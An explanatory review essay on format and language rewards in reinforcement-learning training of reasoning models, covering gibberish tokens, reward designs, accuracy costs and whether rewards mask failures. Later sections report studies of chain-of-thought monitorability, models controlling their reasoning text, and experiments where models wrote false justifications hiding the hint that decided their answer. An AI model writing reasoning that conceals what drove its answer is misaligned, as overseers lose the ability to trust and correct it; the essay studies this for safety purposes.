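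An experiment with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small distilled model, fits this account. To produce unreadable reasoning, the researchers trained the model on grade-school mathematics with a sampling temperature of 1.5 and a bonus for random choices. Over several runs the model wrote more and more stray tokens, such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", while its accuracy rose or held steady. The steps needed for the answer stayed readable, and the model appeared to ignore the stray tokens around them.

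Little or no strange text appeared at a temperature of 1.3 or without the bonus. But after longer training at 1.5 on a wider range of problems, some appeared even when the researchers sampled at a temperature of 1, so training had changed the model itself and the sampling settings were not the only cause. The setup was deliberately extreme, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often it happens in ordinary training.

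In *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*, Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 mark local errors in rewarded outputs from Qwen3-1.7B-Base during the first 50 updates of ordinary GRPO training. At each checkpoint, Claude marked between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens as faulty in the outputs it checked, and GRPO gave them all full credit. "Faulty" here includes miscalculations and irrelevant detours as well as malformed text.

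Their remedy reduces the credit for tokens that are surprising in their context:

```
r = log α + E[log π(v)] − log p
weight = 1 − λ(1 − e^(−r))  if r > 0,  otherwise 1
```

Here p is the probability of the token that the model wrote, and E[log π(v)] is the average log-probability of a token sampled from the model at that point. α sets how unusual a token must be before its credit is reduced, and λ is the largest possible reduction. For example, let α be 0.1 and λ be 0.5. If the model puts almost all of its probability on one token, a different token with a probability of 0.001 gets about half the usual credit. If the probability is spread evenly over 1,000 tokens, every token has a probability of 0.001, so the one written keeps full credit.

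Across eight benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 28.6% to 31.8% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 40.6% to 43.8% for a 4-billion-parameter one. A method that reduces the influence of all improbable tokens, whatever the context, reached only 29.6% and 41.7%. This suggests that crediting leftover tokens holds back learning, but it doesn't show that the reasoning became easier to read.

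### Is unreadable text a sign of unstable training?

If instability were the main cause, gibberish should appear together with falling rewards. Sometimes it does. The Python agent of Xue and colleagues went from unlikely tokens to nonsense within four turns, and abnormal tokens accompanied a collapse in *LongCat-Next*. Averaging over a whole output hid the *LongCat-Next* tokens because they were few among thousands of normal ones.

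The high-temperature experiment shows that gibberish can also spread while accuracy holds steady. So gibberish is a reason to check whether a run is stable, but not proof that it is unstable.

Faulty serving can also become a training problem, because the program that generates the rollouts also serves the model. If it produced garbled text during training, some of that text would end up in outputs with correct answers, and training could reinforce it. Nobody has shown that this happened to R1, but the possibility is a good reason to check the sampler before attributing garbled text to the reward. The ZAYA1 team checked theirs by plotting the sampler's token probabilities against the trainer's. They then recorded which subnetworks each token passed through during sampling and made the trainer use the same ones. After this change, they could use high learning rates that had previously been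 unstable.

### Is it useful compression?

A reward that favors short outputs might push a model toward a dense private shorthand that works as well as normal prose. The researchers who ran the high-temperature experiment tried to produce such a shorthand in a 7-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model by penalizing outputs that missed a target length. With a target of 50 tokens on every problem, the model mostly stopped doing useful calculations and adjusted its text to hit the target exactly. When they lowered the target gradually, outputs shrank to about 180 tokens and remained generally readable, but accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%.

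A milder version, which mixed targets, such as half at 10 tokens and half at 500, worked better. The model answered the short-target problems in about 270 tokens with 86.5% accuracy, compared with 88.8% on the others. So it could shorten its reasoning without losing much accuracy, but the researchers found no reasoning that was both unreadable and effective. A larger model trained for longer might still produce some.

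Compressing reasoning can make it less useful to others even when it still looks normal. In the test by Roytburg and colleagues, the most concise models and the most accurate ones wrote the reasoning that helped weaker models least.

Terse reasoning can also mean that the model relies less on the text to reach its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tracked 40 tasks through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Causal importance, a measure of how much the model uses its chain of thought to reach the answer, fell in 19 tasks, and in 18 it ended below 0.1. A second measure, of whether the reasoning is sufficient for an outside observer to verify the answer, fell in 17.

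The models could solve many of these tasks without any written reasoning, so accuracy could improve regardless of how the text changed. On matrix problems, for example, chains of thought often shrank to a general plan or a partial restatement of the task, without the intermediate results a reader would need to check. Where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points, both measures improved. Written reasoning seems to stay informative when the model needs it to solve the problem. We would expect the opposite if the models were usefully compressing their reasoning.

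## What do format and language rewards teach a model?

Format and language rewards usually get a model to produce the format or language they check for. What else they teach depends largely on how the developer combines them with the reward for correct answers. Some combinations reinforce wrong answers that have the right tags, or penalize correct answers that lack them. Language rewards also tend to reduce accuracy somewhat, and a model may learn a simpler rule than the developer intended, such as always reasoning in Cantonese instead of in the language requested.

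### Three ways to combine the rewards

The simplest way to combine the scores is to add them, as DeepSeek did. In *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) give one point for a correct answer and one for the required format. A variant of their method adds a third point if the reasoning is in the language of the prompt.

Another way is to give credit for correctness only if the form is valid. The strictest example is LANG, a method for training models to reason in many languages (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Language-Adaptive Hint Guidance*). An output gets a reward of 1 if the answer is correct, the tags and answer box are in place, and both the reasoning and the answer are in the question's language. Otherwise it gets 0. *R3S* (2026) also checks for repetition, and gives 0.1 for a wrong answer that passes every check on form.

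*Magistral* (2025), the report on the first reasoning model from the French company Mistral, describes a mixture of the two. A malformed output gets 0 and no further grading. A well-formed one gets 0.1, plus 0.9 if the answer is correct, plus another 0.1 if a classifier finds that the question, reasoning and answer are all in the same language. (Outputs close to the length limit lose up to 0.1.)

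In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) reward format and language only when the answer is correct. A correct answer earns 1 and can earn a further 0.5 for its format and 0.5 for its language. They chose this design after preliminary runs in languages with little training data collapsed or overfitted to the format reward.

The third way is to multiply. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CantoneseLLM v2*, trained two Qwen3 models to reason in Cantonese with this reward:

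```
R = m_lang × g_fmt × (0.5 × r_task + 0.5 × r_aux)
```

Here r_task is the score for the task, and r_aux is the average of the scores for signs of step-by-step reasoning, the length of the reasoning and the length of the response. The format term g_fmt is 1 or 0. The language term m_lang is the product of two factors. For a Cantonese prompt, the first factor is 1 for Cantonese, 0.55 for Chinese text that fits either Cantonese or Mandarin, 0.1 for Mandarin, and 0 for text mostly in Latin letters. The second factor falls from 1 to 0 as the share of simplified characters rises from 5% to 20%, because Hong Kong uses traditional characters.

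If every score is either 0 or 1, multiplying them is the same as requiring all of them to be 1, so LANG's reward is also a product. The two approaches differ only when scores can fall between 0 and 1.

The table compares the rewards for four kinds of output. The CantoneseLLM v2 values are for outputs that get full marks on r_aux, with Mandarin as the wrong language. The values in the third column hold only if the software can still find the answer.

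| Scheme | Correct, well-formed, right language | Correct, well-formed, wrong language | Correct, malformed, right language | Wrong, well-formed, right language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, language variant | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| *Magistral* | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| *R3S* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| LANG (Fan and colleagues) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dobler and colleagues | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| CantoneseLLM v2 (Cheng and colleagues) | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |

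In CantoneseLLM v2, a wrong answer in Cantonese can earn five times as much reward as a correct one in Mandarin, because Cheng and colleagues wanted the language to be non-negotiable. If they had made language a fourth item in the auxiliary reward, r_aux, it would have been worth an eighth of the total. A correct answer in Mandarin could then have earned 0.875, against 0.5 for a wrong one in Cantonese, so the model could have earned more by switching to Mandarin when that helped it answer correctly. This arithmetic doesn't show how a training run with that reward would have turned out.

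### Two groups worked by hand

Suppose a question is too hard for the model, and all four outputs in a GRPO group are wrong. Three have the right tags and one doesn't, so the format scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0:

```
Adding:       rewards 1, 1, 1, 0    mean 0.75, standard deviation 0.433
              advantages +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73

Multiplying:  rewards 0, 0, 0, 0    all equal, so no update
```

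When a format reward is added to the reward for correct answers, training reinforces three wrong answers because of their tags, and it reinforces their wrong reasoning too. This isn't always harmful, because the model needs to learn the tags and the wrong steps may differ from one output to the next.

The problem grows when many questions are too hard for the model but the format is easy to follow. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) shows mathematically that if a well-formed wrong answer earns more than a malformed one, training on such questions favors reasoning that leads to a well-formed output, whether or not the answer is correct.

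The pressure continues even after the model has nearly mastered the format. If 95% of its outputs are valid, a group of 16 still has about a 56% chance of containing at least one invalid output. When that happens on a question the model can't solve, the difference in format alone determines the update.

Making the format reward smaller doesn't help in such a group, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0 give the same advantages as 1, 1, 1 and 0. The 0.1 that *R3S* gives a well-formed wrong answer therefore has the same effect here as a reward of 1.

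CantoneseLLM v2 also has this problem, even though its reward uses multiplication, because half of the score inside the brackets doesn't depend on correctness. If each of the four outputs scores 0.8 on r_aux, their rewards are 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0, and the advantages are again +0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the fourth. Only a scheme that gives every wrong answer zero, like LANG's or that of Dobler and colleagues, produces no update.

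Mistral reduced the effect differently. It subtracts the group's average from each reward but divides the result by the standard deviation across a whole minibatch, the much larger set of outputs used for a single update. With its rewards, the three well-formed wrong answers are 0.05 above their group's average (0.2 against 0.15). In a group where all the answers are well formed and half are correct, each correct answer is 0.45 above average. Both figures are divided by the same number, so the push toward tags is a ninth as strong as the push toward correct answers.

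In the second group, all four answers are correct, but the shares of words in the target language are 0.90, 0.95, 1 and 1:

```
mean 0.9625, standard deviation 0.0415
advantages −1.51, −0.30, +0.90, +0.90
```

Accuracy is 1 for every output, so adding the language score to the accuracy reward gives the same result as multiplying the two. The first output is a correct answer with one word in ten in another language, yet its advantage of −1.51 is lower than the −1 that a wrong answer gets in a group where half the answers are correct. As with DeepSeek's reward, small differences in language determine the entire update when every answer is correct.

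Without division by the group's spread, the first output would be only 0.0625 below average. A wrong answer in an evenly split group would be 0.5 below, eight times as far. *Magistral* compared dividing by the group's spread, dividing by the minibatch's and not dividing, and found no significant difference in benchmark scores or in the growth of output length. Neither measure would show whether the language reward had a stronger effect, so the choice could still matter for language mixing.

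Tolerance for small lapses also weakens this effect. Mistral's classifier gives each part of the output a single label, so an output with a few foreign words would probably still get the bonus. The script factor in CantoneseLLM v2 stays at 1 until simplified characters exceed 5% of the text.

### Strict formats and weak models

If the fourth output in the first group had reached the right answer but left out the box around it, the rewards from *R3S* would still give it 0 and an advantage of −1.73, so training would suppress the only correct solution in the group. LANG's reward would give all four outputs 0, and the model would learn nothing from the solution. If the reward covered only correctness and the parser could read an answer without a box, the same output would get an advantage of +1.73.

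This case is common in models that have only been pretrained, because they often ignore instructions about format. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten such models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on school and competition mathematics. They found that a rigid format reward, such as one that requires a boxed answer, discouraged exploration, lowered the accuracy that a weak model could reach and often led to overthinking. They therefore rewarded only correctness and gave some of the weaker models simpler prompts.

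Average accuracy rose in all ten models, for example from 10.6% to 22.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 27.6% to 49.6% for Mistral Small 24B. These gains show that models can improve without a format reward, but not how much worse they would have done with one.

Rewarding correctness alone did not guarantee readable text either. Mistral 7B's average accuracy rose from 5.3% to 18.6%, but many of its outputs hit the length limit, and when Zeng and colleagues read its responses, they found gibberish in mixed languages.

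Wu and colleagues found the opposite effect in models that had already learned to follow instructions. They tested Qwen2.5 models on MGSM, a set of grade-school word problems in 11 languages. Removing the format reward lowered average accuracy from 75.9% to 71.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 64.7% to 61.6% for the 3-billion-parameter model. During training without this reward, the models often skipped steps, added irrelevant text or repeated themselves, especially in languages such as Thai and Swahili.

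The two results are compatible. An instruction-tuned model can produce the format from the start, so a format reward does little to limit its exploration. The reward that Wu and colleagues used could also give a correct answer its point when the format was wrong. But a pretrained model that is rewarded only when the format is right may get no credit for its first correct solutions.

A model can also satisfy a format check without reasoning. In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,000 logic puzzles with a format reward that included penalties for shortcuts. Wu and colleagues required at least 100 characters of reasoning in their experiments, to prevent the model from writing a minimal piece of text followed directly by the answer. This rules out an empty block, but a model could still reach 100 characters by restating the question.

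Before using any reinforcement learning, Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned their 8-billion-parameter model after removing the reasoning from a quarter of the training examples. The model then left the reasoning block empty in 64.5% of its outputs, and in some of these it wrote its reasoning in the answer instead. A check for tags alone would accept all of these outputs. The researchers' later format check requires exactly one non-empty block at the start and rejects placeholders such as "none", "null" and "no reasoning".

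### How much accuracy does a language reward cost?

The experiments by Fan and colleagues compare ordinary GRPO with the same algorithm plus a language reward. Their main score counts an answer only if it is correct and the whole response is in the question's language. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MMATH, a set of mathematics problems in ten languages:

| Training | English | Thai | French | Average of ten languages |
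|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 6.0 |
| GRPO, no language reward | 30.9 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| GRPO, language reward | 30.2 | 23.6 | 28.2 | 26.3 |
| LANG | 32.1 | 28.5 | 31.1 | 28.6 |

Most of the jump from 3.3 to 26.3 comes from using the right language, because a correct answer reasoned in English scores zero. But the model also seems to have improved at mathematics in these languages. Before training, it got 23.8% of answers right when any language counted, less than the 26.3% it later got under the stricter rule. English accuracy was less than a point lower with the language reward than without it.

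Rewarding an output only if it has the correct answer, the right format and the right language makes rewards rare. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are correct, 80% have the right format and 10% are in the right language, and that these are independent. Only 2.4% of outputs then earn a reward, and a group of 16 has about a 32% chance of containing at least one. If correctness alone counted, the chance would be above 99%.

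LANG gives the model the beginning of a worked solution in the question's language to make successes more common, and shortens this hint as training goes on. It removes the hints sooner for languages in which the model already succeeds often. In a pilot study, every training prompt included a fixed share of the solution. The reward was higher than without hints, but the model did worse on tests, which had no hints, and repeated itself more.

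The language variant by Wu and colleagues had a weaker effect. Their main method, which asks the model to solve each training problem in several languages, had no language reward and left the model reasoning almost entirely in English. With the language reward, the average share of MGSM responses in the question's language rose from 9.6% to 52.3%, and accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.4%. The averages hide large differences between languages:

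| Language | Responses in that language, before training | After training, no language reward | After training, language reward | Accuracy, no language reward | Accuracy, language reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 100.0% | 0.4% | 98.8% | 84.8% | 85.6% |
| Russian | 95.2% | 0.0% | 28.4% | 86.4% | 85.2% |
| Thai | 38.8% | 0.4% | 99.6% | 81.2% | 79.6% |
| Swahili | 40.0% | 1.6% | 22.8% | 36.0% | 26.8% |
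| Bengali | 2.4% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 74.8% | 72.8% |

Each language has only 250 questions, so a difference of two points is five answers and could easily be chance. The drop of 9.2 points in Swahili is harder to attribute to chance. The variant also changed the training prompts so that they all named the language to use, so the reward may not have caused every difference.

Another method controlled the language better and took much less compute. Wu and colleagues took the model trained without a language reward and began its response with a word in the question's language, such as "D'accord" for French. The model then stayed in that language every time, for every language except Swahili. Accuracy was 74.3%, about the same as with the language reward. This suggests that training had mainly changed the model's default language and had not removed its ability to reason in others.

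The broadest evidence comes from Dobler and colleagues, who trained nine models on puzzles in 11 languages. For each model and language, they compared a reward for reasoning in English with a reward for reasoning in the prompt's language. Both rewards usually worked in the languages used for training. The models reasoned in English in 90.7% of outputs with the English reward, and in the prompt's language in 94.9% of outputs with the native-language reward.

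Reasoning in English gave higher accuracy than reasoning in the prompt's language, by an average of 1.3 to 4.1 percentage points depending on the model. The gap was much larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, Chinese, Japanese or German. In a few cases, the model kept reasoning in the prompt's language despite the English reward, and its accuracy was then close to that of the model trained with the native-language reward. This suggests that the advantage comes from reasoning in English rather than from another effect of the reward.

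The accuracy loss was smaller than in earlier work. Dobler and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Qi and colleagues in which a small amount of training made models keep to the chosen language but left them less accurate, in some cases by ten points or more. Longer training may explain the difference, but the selection of cases probably contributes, because the comparison covers only models and languages for which both rewards worked. Each configuration was also run only once. Some models still did badly. After training on Bengali prompts with the native-language reward, Gemma 3 4B was much worse at easy mathematics than before training, while the English reward improved it.

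Dobler and colleagues also used the native-language reward only where at least 2.5% of the model's initial reasoning was in that language. They didn't test this threshold, but a language reward needs some minimum because it has nothing to reinforce in a group where no output uses the language. The Bengali result above fits this, since the model started at 2.4%, but the Russian result shows that frequent use at the start isn't enough.

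Mistral's model reasons in the user's language too, and is less accurate outside English. On AIME 2024 it scored 73.6% in English, and between 63.7% (Chinese) and 69.3% (Spanish) when the problems were translated into six other languages. According to *Magistral*, the model it started from had a similar gap, so these scores don't show that the language reward lowered accuracy.

In CantoneseLLM v2, accuracy rose during the stage with the language multiplier. The larger model's average on a Hong Kong benchmark rose from 64.2 to 73.2, and the smaller model's from 59.2 to 62.8. But both had lost many points in earlier fine-tuning, and neither returned to its score from before that fine-tuning, when the models reasoned mostly in Mandarin (74.4 for the larger model and 69.5 for the smaller). Some of the recovery may also come from changes in answer format, because the benchmark's parser looks for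 an answer letter at the start of the response, and only 10% of the larger model's answers were a bare letter after the previous stage.

### Which rule does the model learn?

Training a model on one format or language doesn't determine what it will do with others. R1-Zero's score on IF-Eval fell, but Mistral's model rose from 86.8 to 87.4 on an internal version of that test, perhaps because its training began from a model already trained to follow instructions.

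Language rewards leave the same ambiguity. If all the training prompts are in Thai, a reward for reasoning in the prompt's language is the same as a reward for reasoning in Thai. When Dobler and colleagues tested models trained this way with prompts in languages the models had not been trained on, the models reasoned in their training language 51.0% of the time, in the prompt's language 35.0%, and in English 9.0%.

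Training a model in a few languages may not be enough to stop it from answering in the wrong one. The first stage of reinforcement learning for CantoneseLLM v2 used arithmetic problems, half in Cantonese, a quarter in standard written Chinese and a quarter in English. Afterwards, when Cheng and colleagues asked the larger model to solve mathematics problems in written Chinese, 87.1% of its outputs were in Cantonese.

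Training on a wider variety of languages seems to help models reason in other languages too. Mistral translated a tenth of its English problems into six languages, and the model could then reason in languages outside that set. Dobler and colleagues used the native-language reward to train models on all 11 languages, and those models also consistently followed the prompt's language in three others, Italian, Korean and Portuguese.

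## How can rewarding good form hide an underlying problem?

Malformed outputs work as a warning sign only because failing runs produce more of them than healthy runs do. A format reward reduces malformed outputs in every run, but can do so without fixing whatever makes some runs fail. Masking here means that the warning sign disappears while the underlying problem remains. The evidence for masking is stronger for tags and tool calls than for language consistency, and weakest for readable prose.

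### The argument in numbers

The argument runs as follows:

1. Malformed outputs are more common in failing runs than in healthy ones.
2. A format reward makes them rare in failing runs too.
3. The reward leaves the cause of the failure in place.
4. So a low rate of malformed outputs no longer shows that a run is healthy.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The likelihood ratio is the share in failing runs divided by the share in healthy ones.

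| Output drawn at random | Failing runs | Healthy runs | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed, no format reward | 60% | 2% | 30 |
| Well-formed, no format reward | 40% | 98% | 0.41 |
| Malformed, with format reward | 3% | 2% | 1.5 |
| Well-formed, with format reward | 97% | 98% | 0.99 |

Suppose one run in ten fails, so the odds of failure are 1 to 9. Without the format reward, seeing a single malformed output raises those odds to 30 to 9, a probability of 77%. With the reward, it raises them only to 1.5 to 9, or 14%. Well-formed outputs also become less reassuring, because seeing one barely changes the probability of failure, whereas without the reward it would lower it from 10% to about 4%.

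A developer sees thousands of outputs, which helps in principle. If every healthy run had a rate of exactly 2% and every failing run exactly 3%, about 1,500 outputs from a failing run would typically bring the ratio back to 30. But healthy runs vary. If their rates range from 1% to 4%, then 3% is ordinary for a healthy run, and more outputs won't change that.

Most of the disagreement is about step 3, because a format reward might fix the underlying fault rather than hide it. The rate of malformed outputs isn't enough to show which has happened. In an example with 100 runs, 10 fail, and the average malformed rate without the reward is 7.8%. If the reward only hides the failures, the average falls to 2.1%. If it fixes nine of the ten failing runs and the last still has a malformed rate of 60%, the average falls to about 2.6%. The rate therefore looks slightly better when the reward has fixed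 nothing. Distinguishing the two cases requires a separate measure of failure, such as accuracy on tasks that the reward doesn't score.

Step 1 can also be false. Accuracy rose in all fifteen runs on translated word problems, whether or not the model stopped using the prompt's language. If a symptom is about as common in healthy runs as in failing ones, suppressing it removes little information about failure.

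### Valid tags around empty or wrong content

Models do produce correctly formatted outputs whose content fails. One of the Cantonese models often wrote valid reasoning tags with nothing between them, but its fine-tuning data caused this, not a format reward. The Indic model that stopped making several calls in one message also kept writing calls that parsed.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero comes closer to showing that a format reward can mask a problem, though the evidence is only suggestive. The model learned to produce the tags that earned a reward while getting worse at following other format instructions. A developer who looked only at the tags would have seen progress. But DeepSeek didn't publish a matching run without the format reward, so we can't tell whether the reward contributed to the decline, made it harder to notice, or did neither.

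Masking is easier to show when software repairs the output. Under constrained decoding, the malformed rate is zero in every run, so it can't be used to tell a healthy run from a failing one. The model may still be assigning most of its probability to tokens that would break the syntax. The ZAYA1 team's change to the sampler removed nearly all the stray characters but did not change the weights, so a developer who judged the checkpoint by its text would think it had recovered.

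A format penalty can hide an underlying problem only if it suppresses the malformed outputs, and it doesn't always do that. Zhang and colleagues first tried a small deduction for each malformed call, but the run degraded again.

### One language imposed on reasoning that would otherwise drift

In DeepSeek's test with a 7B model, language consistency declined without the language reward and held steady with it, which establishes step 2 for language. It is less clear whether the pressure to switch languages remained.

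Two findings suggest that a language reward could hide a model's tendency to reason in English without removing it. Dobler and colleagues found that models trained to reason in the prompt's language were less accurate than models trained to reason in English, so English keeps the advantage that draws models toward it. Wang and colleagues found that most of the intermediate layers in a model reading Hindi puzzles leaned toward Latin script. A model with a language reward might likewise do much of its work in something closer to English and produce Hindi only near the last layers. That is a guess, since the model they examined had learned from DeepSeek's examples and had no language reward of its own.

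In mathematics, a reward for keeping to one language probably hides a weakness in that language rather than a failing run, because the drift into another language usually came with rising accuracy. If a model training on Korean problems starts to reason in English, its developer learns that it works better in English. The reward keeps nearly all the text in Korean, so the developer sees nothing wrong. The evidence suggests masking here too, but this is the least worrying of the cases, because an ordinary benchmark can reveal the weakness by comparing the model's accuracy on the same problems in both languages.

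### Fluent text that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organizations, warns that a model's reasoning may reflect its decisions less faithfully if developers reward that reasoning for being short, taking valid steps or keeping to a certain style. When only the final answer earns a reward, training shapes the reasoning only to help produce that answer. The reasoning is then worth reading because it can contain things that the model would lose reward for putting in the answer, such as an intention to cheat.

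The concern applies more to some of the rewards in use than to others. A check for tags hardly constrains the words between them. A language reward constrains every word but mostly leaves the argument intact. A reward for readable or sensible-looking reasoning would come closest to what the position paper describes, because a model could earn it by writing a plausible argument unrelated to the reasoning it actually used.

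Training pressure can also affect the reasoning indirectly. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so rewarding answers that please people may change both. DeepSeek applied its helpfulness score only to R1's final summary, which would reduce this effect but might not eliminate it. Korbak and colleagues also warn that showing the reasoning to users could create pressure to make it look safe. DeepSeek had already reworked R1's reasoning for its users by rewriting examples in the first person.

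On hard problems, there is a limit to how far a reward can separate the text from the computation. A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all of these models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers. Results from later layers can reach earlier ones only through the tokens that the model writes, so a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the chain of thought. A style reward can't make that text irrelevant to the computation without leaving the model unable to solve the problem, although the model could in principle give the words its own meanings. This limit doesn't apply to problems that the model can solve without writing anything down, and there a reward can shape the text freely.

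That second group of problems is growing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) tracked how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well they can control what their chain of thought looks like. Models whose pretraining made them better at predicting text were also better at reasoning without a chain of thought, and some architecture changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over how their chain of thought looks. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that the researchers don't treat control over the chain of thought as proof of deceit.

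This is a change from a year earlier. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found no meaningful loss of monitorability from reinforcement learning at the scale used then.

The most detailed account of control over reasoning text is OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026. It tested 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks, each of which paired a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters, avoid certain keywords or add a given word to every sentence. The models followed the instruction between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Their reasoning often included a statement that they were breaking the rule, but they kept breaking it.

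Those scores no longer describe the newest models. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of cases when its reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long. Two earlier models did so much less often, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% of cases and GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%.

The March and November results also seem to disagree about reinforcement learning. In March, OpenAI reported that the controllability score of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model fell by more than nine tenths during reinforcement learning, whereas the November study found that such training can increase control. Different kinds of training may explain this. The OLMo model's name, RL-Zero-Math, indicates reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, starting from a pretrained model. R1-Zero was trained similarly and also got worse at following instructions about form.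 Newer models are trained by reinforcement learning on many kinds of tasks, some of which presumably reward following instructions.

These tests measure how a model responds to an instruction, not to a reward. A model that ignores a request to write in lowercase might learn to do it within a few hundred updates if lowercase text received a higher reward. Language rewards usually do change the language of the reasoning. So even the low scores from March were little protection against masking by a reward. OpenAI lists direct optimization of the reasoning as a separate risk and says it is committed to avoiding it in its frontier models. Taken literally, that commitment would rule out a language-consistency reward like DeepSeek's.

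Neither the position paper nor the March study tests a format or language reward, and the summary of the November study doesn't attribute any effect to one. The three sources make it more plausible that such rewards hide an underlying problem, but they don't show that this happens.

Fluent reasoning can leave out what decided the answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic put hints about the answer into test questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases on average and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In a second experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote false arguments for those answers and didn't mention the hint.

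The second experiment rewarded the model for its answer, so it shows that a model can learn to write misleading prose without any reward for style. We can't infer much about the effect of R1's language reward from its 39% rate either, because there is no figure for an R1 trained without that reward. The rates may also overstate the problem. Exame reports an objection by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who showed that a hint can influence the written steps even if the model never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures. Reasoning text can also mislead another model that checks it for violations, although reading it helped in other tests.

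Not every reward on reasoning text makes it less informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded chains of thought for being informative about the model's own output. They used mutual information, which in its standard form is:

```
I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)
```

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output Y before anyone reads the chain of thought C, and H(Y | C) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If a model answers A or B equally often and the reasoning always reveals which, the mutual information is one bit. If the reasoning is a general plan that fits both answers equally well, the mutual information is zero.

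Bakker and Anwar tested the reward on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, one after compression, one after training against a monitor and one after fine-tuning on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. In models without this problem, the reward made unsafe responses easier to predict from the reasoning and made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

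This is good evidence against the strongest version of the concern, that any reward on the reasoning must degrade it. But the reward is for information, which is different from good form. A false argument for answer B could still earn full marks for mutual information, because it predicts answer B perfectly.

The claim that rewarding readable or single-language reasoning can hide unfaithful reasoning has therefore been argued but not tested. Researchers could test it by training the same model with and without a readability reward, then applying the hint test to both versions.

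### Where removing the symptom is the right fix

Sometimes bad form is itself the problem rather than a sign of another one. A tool call that doesn't parse does nothing, however good the idea behind it, and no developer would keep broken calls just as a warning sign. If users need to read the reasoning, rewarding the model for keeping to one language corrects a real fault, even if it makes the model somewhat less accurate.

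Malformed outputs can cause problems as well as signal them. Excluding rollouts with void turns from the updates helped Xue and colleagues' model more than it should have if void turns were only a sign of a deeper fault. Stray tokens are similar, because training can reinforce them. In such cases, step 3 of the masking argument fails, and an early, strict format rule is probably better.

Keeping the text readable also doesn't seem to lower accuracy much, judging by DeepSeek's test of its language reward and the re-run of R1 on a different host. It may require more computing power, however. According to Inc. Russia, earlier work at OpenAI found that a smaller model with long reasoning can sometimes match a stronger one with short reasoning. The smaller model is easier to check but uses more computing power.

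Korbak and colleagues accept part of this. They think supervising the reasoning might make models reason more safely and help on tasks whose results are hard to grade. They also think a small loss of monitorability could be worth a large gain in alignment. They therefore want developers to weigh the effect on monitorability, and don't ask for a ban on such supervision.

### Keeping the warning sign

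The simplest precaution is to log the raw rates of these problems before any software repairs, retries or filters the outputs. For each output, the log would record whether it parsed, why it stopped, whether the reasoning block was empty and how much of it was in each language. Under constrained decoding, it can also record how much probability the model assigned to the tokens that the software blocked. If that probability is 0.6, the model would have broken the syntax more often than not without the constraint, even though the output is valid.

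Such a log reveals problems masked by repair, but not those masked by a reward, because the reward changes the weights and so lowers the raw rate too, as in the example with 3% and 2%. In that case, the log is useful mainly as a record of how the model behaved before the reward took effect. If developers always continue the run with the cleanest log, they could also put a kind of evolutionary pressure on the reasoning, even without explicitly rewarding clean outputs. Korbak and colleagues note that fixing training environments based on what the reasoning reveals can have this effect over several runs.

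Testing formats and properties that earn no reward can catch more problems. A developer can ask for the same tool call in another syntax, or the same answer in another layout, and compare the score with the starting model's, because an unfamiliar format may be hard for any model. Hao and colleagues' tests on tool calls show that a model can fail to produce one format but still have the skill when tested outside it, or produce the format correctly but lack the skill elsewhere.

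The test should use a different kind of format from the one that was rewarded. In the March study, OpenAI used automated search to find prompts that made models follow instructions about their reasoning more often. The gains carried over poorly to new types of instruction, such as leaving out the spaces between words. That result concerns prompts, but training on one pair of tags may generalize just as narrowly, and a test that only renames the tags could fail to show this.

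Emmons and colleagues grade reasoning text for legibility and for missing steps, and these two grades are a suitable measure to track without rewarding. Any generally capable model can do the grading, so it is easy to repeat at each checkpoint. The grades would no longer be a useful check if the developer also used them as a reward.

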